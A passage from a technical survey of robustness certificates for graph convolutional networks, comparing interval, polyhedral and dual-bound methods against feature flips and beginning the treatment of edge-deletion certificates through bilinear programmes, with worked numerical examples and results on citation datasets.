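This version assumes that every feature can change and needs only the largest and smallest entries among the neighbour weights and feature weights. A safe δ_max must cover removals as well as additions, because removing a word of weight −5 raises z as much as adding a word of weight 5. The largest neighbour weight times the largest absolute feature weight covers both, and its negative serves as δ_min.

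According to Zügner and Günnemann, computing the top-q bounds for all nodes takes on the order of h · (N · D + E · q) steps, for h hidden units, N nodes, D features and E edges. For Cora-ML with 8 hidden units and q = 12, that is about 70 million steps, nearly all of them for going through each node's features. The faster bound needs only one pass over a weight matrix of about 23,000 entries and one over the edges.

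### How loose is the cheaper bound?

Suppose five flips can lower a unit's input by 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the budget is two flips. The top-q bound allows a fall of 0.9, which an attacker can achieve. The faster bound allows 1.2, and a box at the input allows 1.4 because one of its corners includes all five flips. With a budget of three, the attacker can lower the input by at most 1.1, but the faster bound allows 1.8, which is looser than the box.

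Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen explain these numbers geometrically. The smallest convex set around all inputs with at most q changes is the intersection of the box and a polytope that limits the total distance moved, with each feature's distance scaled so that a full change counts as 1. For binary features, this intersection is the set that Zügner and Günnemann use in their linear programme when only the total budget applies. Minimising a linear function over the intersection gives the top-q bound, while minimising it over the polytope alone gives q times the extreme change. The polytope has corners far outside the box. With q = 12, for example, one corner represents a paper in which a single word indicator, which should be 0 or 1, equals 12.

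These corners have almost no volume. With 20 features and a budget of 2, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's formulas show that the polytope fills less than a trillionth of the box and is only about 0.002% larger than the intersection. But a linear function reaches its extremes at corners, so volume is a poor guide to how good the resulting bounds are. CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks, ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks when Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the top-q calculation to it.

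Huang and colleagues had used the looser shape for text. They took all sentences with exactly one substitution, moved each one q times as far from the original, and enclosed the results and the original sentence. The bounds on a first-layer unit are its lowest and highest values over these points. In one of their examples, a short sentence with up to three typos has 2,951 variants, and bounding all of them takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

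### From the first layer to the margin

Once every first-layer unit has a range, three abstract transformers propagate the ranges through the rest of the network. Let r_n and s_n be the lower and upper bounds of a hidden value at node n.

For the neighbour sum, all weights are positive, so the smallest sum comes from the smallest inputs and the largest from the largest:

r_sum = Σ_n Â_vn · r_n and s_sum = Σ_n Â_vn · s_n.

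Multiplication by the weight matrix uses the same interval arithmetic as the dual method's deeper layers, with negative weights swapping the lower and upper bounds.

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the certifier applies it to both ends of the range. A range from −0.75 to 0.25 becomes 0 to 0.25. The certifier doesn't need a line or triangle to approximate the ReLU, and every value in the new range is the ReLU's output for some value in the old one.

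The same rules work for the whole graph. Let R and S hold the lower and upper bounds of all hidden units at all nodes, and split the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere. One layer is then

R_new = ReLU(Â R W⁺ + Â S W⁻ + b)

S_new = ReLU(Â S W⁺ + Â R W⁻ + b).

These are ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly, and they remove the need to extract a neighbourhood for each target. Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes and seven classes, so the dual method needs almost 18,000 separate bounds to certify the whole graph, whereas the interval certifier computes ranges for every node in one pass through the hidden layers.

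In the last step, Liu and colleagues subtract the two classes' columns of the last weight matrix and then bound the margin directly. Huang and colleagues instead compute a range for each class score and subtract the rival's upper bound from the predicted class's lower bound. If both classes give weight 1 to a hidden value between 0 and 2, that value cancels out of Liu and colleagues' margin. With separate score ranges it doesn't cancel, which makes the lower bound on the margin 2 too low. Cora-ML has only 42 ordered pairs of classes, and all nodes share the resulting weight differences, so the more precise bound takes little extra computation.

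### The two-node example, abstracted at different points

In the two-node example, the margin is h₁ − h₂ − 1.3, and its true minimum under one flip is 0.2. A box at the input lets all six features range from 0 to 1. Unit 1 then lies between 0 and 2, and unit 2 lies between −1.25 and 0.75 before its ReLU. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0 − 0.75 − 1.3 = −2.05.

Liu and colleagues' method starts from the same first-layer ranges as the dual method, 1.5 to 2 for unit 1 and −0.75 to 0.25 for unit 2. The ReLU turns the second range into 0 to 0.25. Both nodes have the same ranges, so the second neighbour sum leaves them unchanged, and the margin is at least 1.5 − 0.25 − 1.3 = −0.05. Because this lower bound is negative, the method cannot certify the prediction, even though it is robust.

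The abstraction could also start between these two points, after the first neighbour sum but before the weight matrix. One flip changes an averaged feature by at most 0.5, so features 1 and 2 would range from 0.5 to 1 and feature 3 from 0 to 0.5.

| Where the box first appears | Unit 1 | Unit 2 before ReLU | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the input | 0 to 2 | −1.25 to 0.75 | −2.05 |
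| after the first neighbour sum | 1 to 2 | −0.75 to 0.25 | −0.55 |
| after the first weight matrix | 1.5 to 2 | −0.75 to 0.25 | −0.05 |
| no box (exact) | 1.5 to 2 | −0.75 to 0.25 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the box allows features 1 and 2 to fall together, which takes two flips, so unit 1 can drop to 1. Starting the intervals after the weight matrix removes this error, because sorting the changes finds the true extremes of each unit. Starting them after the ReLU would be harder, because the effects of separate flips no longer add up there and sorting cannot in general find the worst case.

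### Two remaining losses

Each of the three transformers gives the tightest bounds possible when every value has its own range. The remaining error arises because ranges do not record relationships between values, whether between units of the same node or between different nodes.

At a single node, the certifier selects the worst flips separately for each hidden unit. In the example, unit 1 falls to 1.5 only if feature 1 or 2 is removed, and unit 2 rises to 0.25 only if feature 3 is added. The bound of −0.05 assumes that both changes happen, although the budget allows only one flip. After either removal, unit 2 actually outputs 0 instead of 0.25, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.25 between the bound and the true value. With more hidden units, the certifier can combine incompatible flips in more ways.

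The certifier loses precision between nodes because it counts the full budget again for every neighbour. The two-node example does not show this loss, because u and v have the same neighbours with the same weights, and the worst flip for unit 1 is the same at both. Suppose instead that a target node averages the hidden values of four neighbours, each with weight 0.25, and that flipping one feature of a neighbour lowers that neighbour's hidden value by 1 and doesn't affect the other three. An attacker with one flip can lower the average by 0.25. The interval certifier allows for the flip in every neighbour's range, so it lowers all four values and reports a fall of 1.

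If each of those four values were an average over four separate nodes in the previous layer, the true effect of a flip would shrink to 1/16, while the interval bound would still be 1. Averaging normally limits the effect of a single altered neighbour, but interval bounds don't account for this. They lose the most precision when the neighbours depend on few of the same inputs, because no single flip can then affect many of them.

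The dual method avoids much of this error because it traces the margin back to the features and subtracts the budget only once, at the end. In the four-neighbour case, it gives the exact fall of 0.25 as long as the hidden values stay positive. In the two-node example, its bound is 0.075, which is enough for a proof.

With the best slopes, the dual bound is never lower than the interval bound if both start from the same first-layer ranges. Every point that the linear programme allows also lies within those ranges, so the programme minimises over a smaller set. With the default slopes, the dual bound can be lower. For example, if a unit has a positive weight in the margin and a range from −1 to 1, the default line allows its output to fall to −0.5, whereas the interval rule stops at 0. Both bounds are sound, so a certifier could compute both and keep the higher one.

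### Measured speed and precision

Liu and colleagues compared their two versions with the dual method on the same three citation networks that Zügner and Günnemann had used, again with 10% of the nodes labelled. Their GCNs had 8 units in the first hidden layer. For each method, they found the largest budget q it could certify for each node and averaged these budgets over the nodes. The times are for certifying all nodes, averaged over several budgets.

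| Dataset | Average largest certified q: dual | Top-q intervals | q times the extreme | Time: dual | Top-q intervals | q times the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.82 | 7.26 | 6.34 | 24.38 s | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Citeseer | 6.75 | 3.79 | 3.35 | 16.53 s | 1 s | under 1 s |
| PubMed | 9.65 | 5.78 | 5.10 | 89.73 s | 6 s | 1 s |

Top-q intervals certified 43% to 60% of the budget that the dual method certified, and ran about 15 to 24 times faster. The faster bound reduced the certified budget by about another 12%. It saved almost no time on Cora-ML and Citeseer, where the top-q version already took a second or less, but on PubMed it cut the time from 6 seconds to 1.

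Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to treating each hidden unit independently. This accounts for both losses above if the same unit at two nodes counts as two units. In their plots, all the methods certify almost the same number of nodes at small budgets, but the interval methods certify fewer than the others as q grows. That fits the explanation, because a larger budget gives the certifier more flips to count several times. The interval methods' running time barely changes with q, while the dual method's tends to rise.

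In the caption to those plots, however, Liu and colleagues write that their methods "generally outperform the baseline model in most cases". This does not fit their table, where the dual method has the higher certified budget on all three datasets, so the only advantage of intervals in this experiment is speed.

The dual method certified every node of PubMed in a minute and a half, so someone who needs to do that only once has little reason to use the faster interval certifier and accept a certificate for 5.78 flips instead of 9.65. The interval certifier also provides no candidate attack, because it selects a different set of flips for each unit. A node it fails to certify therefore stays undecided, whereas the dual method selects a single set of flips and can try it on the real network.

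Speed matters more during training, which recomputes the bounds at every step. Huang and colleagues trained text classifiers on interval bounds and reported much higher verified accuracy with little change in ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues left robust training for future work. Given how much robust training raised the dual certificates, their figures probably understate what intervals could certify on a network trained to have tight intervals.

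Exact verifiers also still use interval ranges as a preliminary step, where a loose bound slows verification but does not change the final answer. The algorithms in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) and *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) both propagate bounds layer by layer. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the top-q idea to edges by counting only the most harmful edge changes that each node's budget permits.

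Liu and colleagues suggested replacing intervals with zonotopes to get a more precise certifier that still runs forwards. Chen and colleagues instead chose polyhedra, which can express each hidden value in terms of the original features and so track which flips it depends on.

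## Polyhedra that keep the input features as variables (2024-2026)

An interval certifier fails on the two-node example because it does not record which flip produces each extreme value. Chen and colleagues keep this information by bounding every hidden value with two linear functions of the original features, so their certifier can compute how a single flip affects all hidden units together. They posted the method as a preprint in May 2024 and published it in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2026.

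### Why the abstraction can start at the input

Let x stand for all the features in the target's neighbourhood. For each hidden value h, the certifier stores a lower function L and an upper function U, both linear in x (plus a constant), such that

L(x) ≤ h ≤ U(x) for every allowed x.

An interval certifier stores two numbers in place of these lower and upper functions. At the input, it replaces each binary feature with the range from 0 to 1 and so loses the budget. The polyhedral domain represents each feature x_i exactly, with L(x) = U(x) = x_i, and keeps the budget as a separate condition on x. Because the bounds at every layer are functions of the same x, a polyhedral certifier can still impose that condition after the last layer.

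The enclosing set therefore contains a combination of hidden values only if a single allowed x fits all of them. If only one flip is allowed, two units that need different flips to reach their extreme values cannot both reach them, unless the slack between L and U allows it.

DeepPoly also stores two linear bounds per value, but it usually encloses the input in a box, which would lose the flip budget.

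### Weights and neighbour sums

The weights in a neighbour sum are all positive, so lower functions add up to a lower function and upper functions to an upper one:

L_sum = Σ_n Â_vn · L_n and U_sum = Σ_n Â_vn · U_n.

In the multiplication by the weight matrix, a negative weight swaps the two. With W⁺ for the positive entries and W⁻ for the negative ones,

L_new = Σ_k W⁺_k · L_k + Σ_k W⁻_k · U_k + b

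U_new = Σ_k W⁺_k · U_k + Σ_k W⁻_k · L_k + b.

These rules replace the numbers in Liu and colleagues' interval rules with functions. The advantage is that functions can cancel. If y = x, both functions for y are x, so the computed difference x − y is exactly 0, whereas intervals gave a range from −1 to 1.

L and U are identical up to the first ReLU because the first neighbour sum and weight matrix are linear, so the certifier has not needed to approximate anything. L and U start to differ only at a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive.

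### One lower line for the ReLU

Let r and s again be the lower and upper pre-activation bounds of a unit with input z. If r ≥ 0, both functions pass through unchanged, and if s ≤ 0, both become 0. An undecided unit, with r < 0 < s, needs one straight line above the ReLU and one below it.

The upper line is the same as in the dual method, h ≤ s(z − r)/(s − r). Below the ReLU there is a choice, since h ≥ ωz holds for every slope ω between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues choose the slope that encloses the smallest area between the two lines. That area is

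½ (s − r)(s − ω(r + s)).

If r + s is positive, the range extends further above zero than below it, and a larger ω makes the area smaller. The best slope is then 1, which gives the bound h ≥ z. If r + s is negative, the best slope is 0, which gives h ≥ 0. If r = −s, every slope gives the same area.

To express the result in terms of x, the certifier substitutes U for z in the upper line and L for z in the lower one. This is sound because both lines have nonnegative slope.

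The triangle relaxation keeps both lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, while the polyhedral domain has to give one up. Suppose that a margin equals

ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.1,

with z between −1 and 2. (The term −0.5z could come from another unit whose ReLU is always active.) The smallest possible value is 0.1, at z = 0, and the triangle gives exactly this. The minimum-area rule selects slope 1, which turns the bound into 0.5z + 0.1. At z = −1 that is −0.4, so the proof fails. The default slope of Zügner and Günnemann, s/(s − r), is 2/3 here and gives about −0.07, which also fails. A slope of ½ would give 0.1.

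A small area thus does not guarantee a good bound on the margin, because the rule is applied to each unit separately and does not account for how the rest of the network uses that unit's output. The default slope has the same weakness, and neither rule is always better. For example, if the range is −2 to 1 and the margin contains the unit's output only once, with weight 1, the minimum-area rule gives that output a lower bound of 0, which is tighter than the default slope's −0.67.

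### Spending the budget last

After the last layer, the certifier has a linear lower bound on the margin,

margin ≥ c + Σ_n Σ_i a_ni · x_ni,

where n runs over the nodes in the neighbourhood and i over their features. The remaining task is to find the allowed flips that lower the right-hand side the most. As in the dual method, let Δ_ni be the amount by which flipping x_ni lowers the bound, or 0 if the flip would raise it. These amounts simply add up, so the attacker wants the largest total of at most Q values of Δ, with at most q from any one node.

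The certifier makes the same selection as the dual method, keeping the q largest values at each node and then taking the Q largest of those. Suppose q = 2 and Q = 3, and the flips at one node would lower the bound by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and those at another by 0.5 and 0.1. The three largest values all belong to the first node, which exceeds the local budget of two flips. Keeping two per node leaves 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the three largest of these lower the bound by 2.2 in total.

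Greedy selection is exact here. Suppose an allowed set of flips includes one outside its node's q largest. The set contains at most q flips from that node, so it omits at least one of the node's q largest. Replacing the outside flip with an omitted one keeps the set within both budgets and does not reduce the total. Repeating this leaves only flips that the certifier kept, and no Q of those can add up to more than the Q largest.

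The argument holds only if every flip uses the same amount of the budget. If deleting a technical term used 6 units of a budget of 10 and adding a common word used 5, choosing the flips would be a knapsack problem. When the deletion does 0.7 damage and two possible additions do 0.5 each, picking flips by damage per unit of budget selects the deletion and leaves no room for an addition. The total is then 0.7, although the two additions together would do 1.0. A certifier that used 0.7 as the worst case would be unsound. It could instead allow fractions of a flip, which may overestimate the damage but never underestimates it.

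### The two-node example

The margin in the two-node example is h₁ − h₂ − 1.3, and the attacker has one flip. Write X₁ for the sum of feature 1 over both nodes, and X₂ and X₃ in the same way. The inputs to the hidden units, which are equal at u and v, are

z₁ = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ and z₂ = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₃ − 1.25.

Unit 1 ranges from 1.5 to 2, so its lower and upper functions both stay equal to z₁. Unit 2 ranges from −0.75 to 0.25 and is undecided. Its upper line is 0.25z₂ + 0.1875, and because the range extends further below zero, the minimum-area rule makes its lower line 0. In terms of the features,

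0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.125X₁ + 0.125X₃ − 0.125.

The second neighbour sum averages two identical pairs of functions and leaves them as they are. Since h₂ has a negative weight in the margin, its upper function goes into the lower bound, which comes out the same as the dual method's:

margin ≥ 0.375X₁ + 0.5X₂ − 0.125X₃ − 1.175.

The most harmful flip again removes feature 2 and lowers the right-hand side from 0.575 to 0.075. The bound is still positive, so the prediction is robust.

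Intervals gave −0.05 because they combined two flips that together exceed the attacker's budget. In the linear bound, these flips affect separate terms, and the budget allows only one of them. The term for feature 1 also includes a dependence that intervals ignore. Removing that feature lowers unit 1 by 0.5 but also lowers the upper function of unit 2 by 0.125, so the net loss is only 0.375.

| How the certifier bounds the values | What limits the features | Lower bound on the margin |
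|---|---|---|
| intervals | box at the input | −2.05 |
| two linear functions | box at the input | −1.675 |
| intervals | one flip, applied in the first layer only | −0.05 |
| two linear functions | one flip | 0.075 |
| exact values | one flip | 0.2 |

Most of the gain in this example comes from the budget. With a box at the input, linear functions improve the bound only from −2.05 to −1.675, and no analysis of that box could do better than −1.3.

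The triangle relaxation gives the same 0.075, because only the upper side of unit 2's triangle affects the result here. Dropping one of the lower sides therefore loses no precision in this example.

The whole gap between 0.075 and 0.2 comes from that upper side. It meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, so the margin bound is exact when feature 1 disappears (z₂ = −0.75, margin 0.2) and when feature 3 appears (z₂ = 0.25, margin 0.45). The bound is too low only when feature 2 disappears, by the same 0.125 as in the dual method. To remove this error, a certifier would have to treat negative and positive z₂ as separate cases. If z₂ is negative, the margin is z₁ − 1.3, which is at least 0.2, and if z₂ is positive, the attacker has already used the flip on feature 3, so the margin is 0.45.

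### Substituting backwards

The transformers above work forwards, from the features to the margin, and their functions would be very long if written out in full. On Cora-ML, each node has 2,879 features, so the function for a first-layer unit at a node with four neighbours depends on 14,395 features, and every hidden unit at every node has its own function. Backward substitution avoids writing these functions out. For each undecided ReLU, the certifier stores only the slopes and constants of its two lines. It then works back from the margin to the features, as the dual method does.

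With more than one hidden layer, going backwards can also give a tighter bound. For example, suppose a first-layer unit computes a = ReLU(x), where x ranges from −1 to 1, and two second-layer units compute p = a + 1 and q = a. The second-layer inputs are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the margin p − q is always 1. Going forwards, the certifier bounds p from below by 0 + 1 and q from above by 0.5x + 0.5. The difference is 0.5 − 0.5x, which falls to 0 at x = 1. Going backwards, the certifier rewrites p − q as a + 1 − a, so a cancels before the certifier has to replace it with a linear bound, and the resulting bound on the margin is 1.

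With a single hidden layer, the two directions give the same result as long as the certifier subtracts one class's weights from the other's before computing any bounds.

For a GCN with one hidden layer, the polyhedral and dual certifiers can use the same ranges in the first layer, and they use the same upper line and select flips in the same way. They differ only in the slope of the lower line, which is 0 or 1 in the polyhedral certifier and s/(s − r) by default in the dual one. The dual method allows every slope from 0 to 1, including the polyhedral choices, so a fully optimised dual bound is never worse than the polyhedral bound from the same ranges. The polyhedral method offers a different fixed choice of slope, which needs no optimisation.

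Deeper networks allow another possible improvement, because backward substitution can start at any hidden unit as well as at the margin. The greedy step then gives numerical bounds on that unit's input. These can be much tighter than the bounds from the interval arithmetic that Zügner and Günnemann used beyond the first hidden layer, because the greedy step counts the budget once for the whole neighbourhood. In the earlier example of a target that averages four neighbours, it gives the true fall of 0.25, whereas interval arithmetic gives 1.

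### A candidate attack, and what "complete" means here

When the bound is not positive, Chen and colleagues try the selected flips on the real network, as Zügner and Günnemann do. If the prediction changes, the flips are a counterexample.

Chen and colleagues use this test to build a second certifier, which marks a node as robust unless it finds a counterexample. They prove that it is complete, meaning that it marks every robust node as robust, because if no allowed change alters a prediction, the selected flips do not alter it either. A certifier that tried ten random flips would also be complete in this sense. Much of the verification literature uses "complete" for a verifier that settles every case, which this certifier does not do. How close the resulting upper bound is to the true share of robust nodes depends on how harmful the selected flips are.

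Nodes that pass this test but have no proof of robustness form what Chen and colleagues call the uncertainty region. A small change to the two-node example produces such a node. If the score of class B were h₂ + 1.4 instead of h₂ + 1.3, every margin would fall by 0.1. The lower bound would be −0.025, so there would be no proof. The selected flip would remove feature 2, and the real network would then have a margin of 0.1, so there would be no counterexample. The prediction would be robust, but neither certifier could prove it.

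This region shrinks when a tighter relaxation proves more nodes robust or a better attack disproves the robustness of more of the others. Its size is therefore a fairer measure of a method than the certified share alone, which also depends on how robust the network is.

### Results on the citation networks

The preprint compares two versions of the polyhedral certifier with the interval and dual methods. To compute the pre-activation bounds, Poly-TopK adds up the most extreme individual changes, while Poly-Max multiplies the single most extreme change by the budget, which gives a looser bound. The table shows the share of nodes that each method certified on Cora with a budget of 10 flips.

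| Method | Certified nodes | As a number out of 2,995 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 13.72% | 411 |
| Dual | 55.03% | 1,648 |
| Poly-Max | 51.39% | 1,539 |
| Poly-TopK | 55.16% | 1,652 |

On this dataset, the polyhedral certifier with the tighter ranges certified four times as many nodes as intervals did, but only four more nodes than the dual method. Such a small difference would be expected if the polyhedral and dual methods differ mainly in the slope of the lower line.

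The preprint's table of datasets appears to swap Cora and Citeseer. It gives Cora the statistics that Zügner and Günnemann list for Citeseer, which has 3,312 nodes, and gives Citeseer those of Cora-ML, which has 2,995. Judging by the node counts in the last column, the mistake is probably confined to the table of statistics, and the results for Cora belong to Cora-ML. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of nodes out of 2,995, but neither 13.72% nor 55.03% is possible out of 3,312 unless the figures are averages over several runs.

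Chen and colleagues conclude that their method gives tighter bounds and runs faster. On PubMed, however, a corrected version of the dual method leaves a smaller uncertainty region. Zügner and Günnemann found that the choice of slopes matters most on PubMed, so a different fixed rule for the slopes could plausibly worsen the results there.

For one hidden layer, the two methods need nearly the same amount of arithmetic, so the shorter running time probably comes from how the programs organise the work, for example by processing many target nodes together.

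### First-layer ranges still matter

Poly-Max certified 113 fewer nodes than Poly-TopK, although both keep the features as variables and apply the budget exactly at the end. The loss comes from the ReLUs. Their lines depend on r and s, which the certifier has to compute first.

Suppose a unit's unperturbed input is 1, five flips can lower it by 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and five others can raise it by the same amounts. With a budget of two flips, adding the two largest changes in each direction gives a range from 0.1 to 1.9, so the unit is always active and its ReLU needs no approximation. Using twice the largest change gives a range from −0.2 to 2.2, so the unit counts as undecided. Its upper line then allows an output of 1.1 when no feature has changed and the true output is 1. At an input of 0.1, the lowest that two flips can produce, the line allows an output of 0.275 instead of 0.1.

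Units that are undecided under both calculations also lose precision. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where its height is s·|r|/(s + |r|), so the error there doubles if both ends of the range are twice as far from zero.

Even so, Poly-Max certified 1,128 more nodes than the interval certifier did. With intervals, an overly wide first-layer range directly loosens the bound on the margin. In Poly-Max, it affects only the linear bounds on undecided ReLUs, while decided units still pass on their exact dependence on the features.

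### One attack against all nodes

Chen and colleagues also evaluate their certifier in the collective setting, where an attacker must use one set of flips against all predictions at once. This setting also arises whenever a classifier makes many predictions from a single input, such as a label for each pixel of an image or each word of a sentence.

Suppose three nodes each have a lower bound of 0.4 on their margin before any attack, and three possible flips each lower the bound of a different node by 0.5 and leave the others unchanged. With a budget of two flips, every node is vulnerable on its own, so a node-by-node count certifies none of them. But the attacker can overturn at most two of the three predictions, so a collective certificate would guarantee that at least one survives, without identifying which.

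Linear functions of the features suit this problem because the bounds for different nodes refer to the same x. An interval certifier keeps only a final number for each node, so it cannot detect that the numbers for A and B rely on different flips.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two classes. Let b_t(x) be the lower bound on the margin of node t, and M_t the largest value it takes over all allowed x. One can then bound the attacker's success by solving

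maximise Σ_t s_t, subject to b_t(x) ≤ (1 − s_t) · M_t for every node t,

where x stays within the budget and each s_t is 0 or 1. Setting s_t to 1 counts node t as lost, and the constraint permits this only if the flips push its bound to zero or below. A node whose bound is already negative without an attack counts as lost from the start. All remaining nodes keep their predictions, however the attacker spends the budget.

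Greedy selection no longer works here, because a flip that helps to overturn one prediction may do nothing for the next. The problem includes maximum coverage as a special case, the NP-hard problem of picking a few sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Allowing fractional flips and fractional s_t turns it into a linear programme, which is easier to solve and never underestimates the damage. For A, B and C, the attacker could then use 0.8 of a flip on each of two nodes and the remaining 0.4 on the third, for a maximum of 2.5 lost nodes. The true count is a whole number, so at most 2 nodes are lost, and the relaxed problem still proves that one prediction survives.

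### Training on the polyhedral bound

The calculation uses only sums, products and selections of the largest values, so gradients can pass through it during training. The robust losses that Zügner and Günnemann used need only a lower bound on each margin, so the polyhedral bound can replace the dual one. Chen and colleagues found that training with their bounds can make GCNs more robust, but the gains over training with the dual method were mixed.

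The minimum-area rule is awkward for training because a small change in a unit's range can cause a large change in its lower line. If training shifts the range from between −1.01 and 1 to between −0.99 and 1, the slope of the lower line jumps from 0 to 1, and the lowest output that the line allows drops from 0 to −0.99. The default slope of the dual method changes only from 0.498 to 0.503. Gradients describe how the bound changes on either side of such a jump but not the jump itself, so an update that should raise the certified margin can lower it. How often this happens in practice depends on how many units have ranges nearly symmetrical around zero.

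## Edge changes bounded by optimisation (2019-2020)

All the certificates so far assume a fixed Â, but an attacker who adds or deletes edges changes it. Three works from 2019 and 2020 treated the worst case over such changes as an optimisation problem. One kept the standard GCN, for which the problem is hard to solve. The other two used a different normalisation, which makes the problem much easier but means they certify a different network.

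### Why edges are harder than features

A path of three nodes, with edges a–b and b–c, has degrees 2, 3 and 2, counting self-loops. Deleting the edge b–c changes them to 2, 2 and 1.

| Weight in Â | Path a–b–c | After deleting b–c |
|---|---|---|
| a on itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| between a and b | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 | 0.5 |
| b on itself | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 0.5 |
| between b and c | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 | 0 |
| c on itself | 0.5 | 1 |

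One deletion changes four of the five weights. The weight between a and b rises by 22%, although the attacker has not touched a.

Attacks appear to exploit this normalisation. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, reports that Nettack, an attack from 2018, tends to connect its target to nodes with few neighbours. He suggests that this may be because a GCN gives such nodes larger weights.

If only edges can change, the first layer multiplies Â by known features, so its output is linear in Â. The second layer multiplies Â by hidden values that already depend on Â, which introduces products of unknowns.

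Finally, a certifier loses precision if it ignores that the same edge acts in every layer. Suppose nodes i and j share an edge, which makes all weights 0.5, and their single features are 0 and 1. The only hidden unit computes ReLU(z − 0.5), where z is the neighbour sum, and the margin at i is 0.1 minus the second neighbour sum. With the edge, z is 0.5 at both nodes, so both hidden values are 0 and the margin is 0.1. Without the edge, the hidden value of j rises to 0.5 but no longer reaches i, so the margin is still 0.1 and the prediction is robust. But a certifier that bounds the layers separately also allows for a graph that lacks the edge in the first layer and has it in the second. Half of j's hidden value then reaches i, and the margin appears to fall to −0.15.

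### Optimising over the normalised matrix

Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, presented the first certificate for GCNs under edge changes, though it covers only deletions. They assumed that an attacker may already have inserted up to q edges at any node and up to Q in total. The unknown clean graph is then one of the graphs that can be obtained by deleting edges from the present graph within these budgets. If the GCN makes the same prediction on all of them, the inserted edges cannot have changed it. The certificate also covers an attacker who will delete edges from the present graph within the same budgets, but not one who will add edges to it.

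For features, Zügner and Günnemann had let each binary entry take any value from 0 to 1. Doing the same with the edges is not enough, because the entries of Â are not convex functions of them. They therefore made the entries of Â the variables of the optimisation and worked out which values the budgets permit. Since node i can lose at most q edges, its degree d_i (self-loop included) cannot fall below d_i − q, and each weight between two neighbours satisfies

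0 ≤ Â_ij ≤ 1 / √((d_i − q)(d_j − q)).

On the path with q = 1, this formula lets the weight between a and b rise to 0.71. The true maximum is 0.5, because a has no other edge to lose. If an edge survives, the degree of each endpoint still includes the node itself and its neighbour, so a tighter formula would keep both factors under the root at 2 or more. Because the relaxed problem uses an interval, it also allows a weight of 0.2, although the weight between a and b in a real graph can only be 0, 0.41 or 0.5.

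Bounds on individual entries of Â do not enforce the budget. Every edge's interval contains 0, so together these intervals allow the attacker to delete all edges, just as a box around binary features allows every feature to flip. Zügner and Günnemann therefore derived further constraints on each row of Â and on the whole matrix.

A row constraint can limit how far the total weight of a row falls. Deleting an edge never lowers the weights of the surviving edges, so q deletions at a node can reduce its row total by at most the sum of its q largest neighbour weights. If the neighbour weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and the attacker can delete one edge, the total can fall by at most 0.3, whereas the separate intervals would allow a fall of 0.7. In abstract interpretation, linear constraints like this one define a polyhedron that contains all reachable matrices, along with spurious ones that correspond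 to no graph.

### The bilinear programme

The method uses linear relaxations for the ReLUs, as the feature certificate did. For a GCN with one hidden layer, let g_v be the hidden vector of node v multiplied by the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. The certifier then has to solve

minimise Σ_v Â_tv · g_v + constant,

where t is the target. The constraints on Â are linear, and so are those that tie each hidden value to Â through the first layer. The objective is bilinear, which means that it is linear in Â for fixed hidden values and linear in the hidden values for fixed Â, but not linear in both together. Zügner and Günnemann call the problem a jointly constrained bilinear programme, because the hidden values have to fit the same Â that multiplies them. This joint constraint rules out the impossible graph that produced −0.15 above.

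In the example with nodes i and j, only two matrices are reachable. Suppose that the constraints leave just the mixtures of these two. The weight x between i and j then lies between 0 and 0.5, and each node has weight 1 − x on itself. The hidden value of i is always 0, that of j is h = 0.5 − x, and the margin is

0.1 − x · h = 0.1 − x(0.5 − x).

The margin's minimum is 0.0375, at x = 0.25. No graph has this weight, and both real graphs have a margin of 0.1, so relaxing the matrix loses some precision. The minimum is still positive, which proves robustness. However, a solver cannot find this minimum by checking the corners of the allowed set, because it lies strictly between the two real matrices.

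The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) is a standard way to bound such products. It multiplies pairs of known inequalities and replaces the product x · h with a new variable w. For example, x ≤ 0.5 and h ≥ 0 give (0.5 − x)h ≥ 0, which becomes w ≤ 0.5h. Similarly, h ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0 give w ≤ 0.5x. The problem is now a linear programme, but w can be as large as 0.125 when the real product is 0.0625. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.025, so the proof fails.

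Branch and bound improves the result by splitting the problem. If x is at most 0.25, then h is at least 0.25, and multiplying these two inequalities gives

w ≤ 0.25(x + h) − 0.0625 = 0.0625.

The other half, where x is at least 0.25, gives the same limit. The margin is now at least 0.0375 in both halves, so one split is enough for a proof.

| How the certifier treats the edge | Lower bound on the margin |
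|---|---|
| each layer separately | −0.15 |
| linear relaxation of the product | −0.025 |
| linear relaxation after one split | 0.0375 |
| bilinear programme, solved exactly | 0.0375 |
| the two real graphs | 0.1 |

Each iteration of the search solves a linear programme with an ordinary solver and refines a lower and an upper bound on the minimum. Reaching the exact minimum can take infinitely many iterations, but only its sign matters, so the search stops once the lower bound is positive or the upper bound is negative. If the lower bound is positive, the node is robust. If the upper bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point found may be a spurious matrix or use a hidden value that no ReLU would produce. More splitting cannot settle such a node, but exact verifiers can because they keep each edge as a yes-or-no variable.

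### Results for deletions in 2020

Zügner and Günnemann designed their own branching scheme, which converged faster than the standard one and gave tighter bounds. On Cora-ML, about 80% of searches ended within 50 iterations, each of which required solving a linear programme. The feature certificates need no solver, so certifying against edge deletions took far more work per node.

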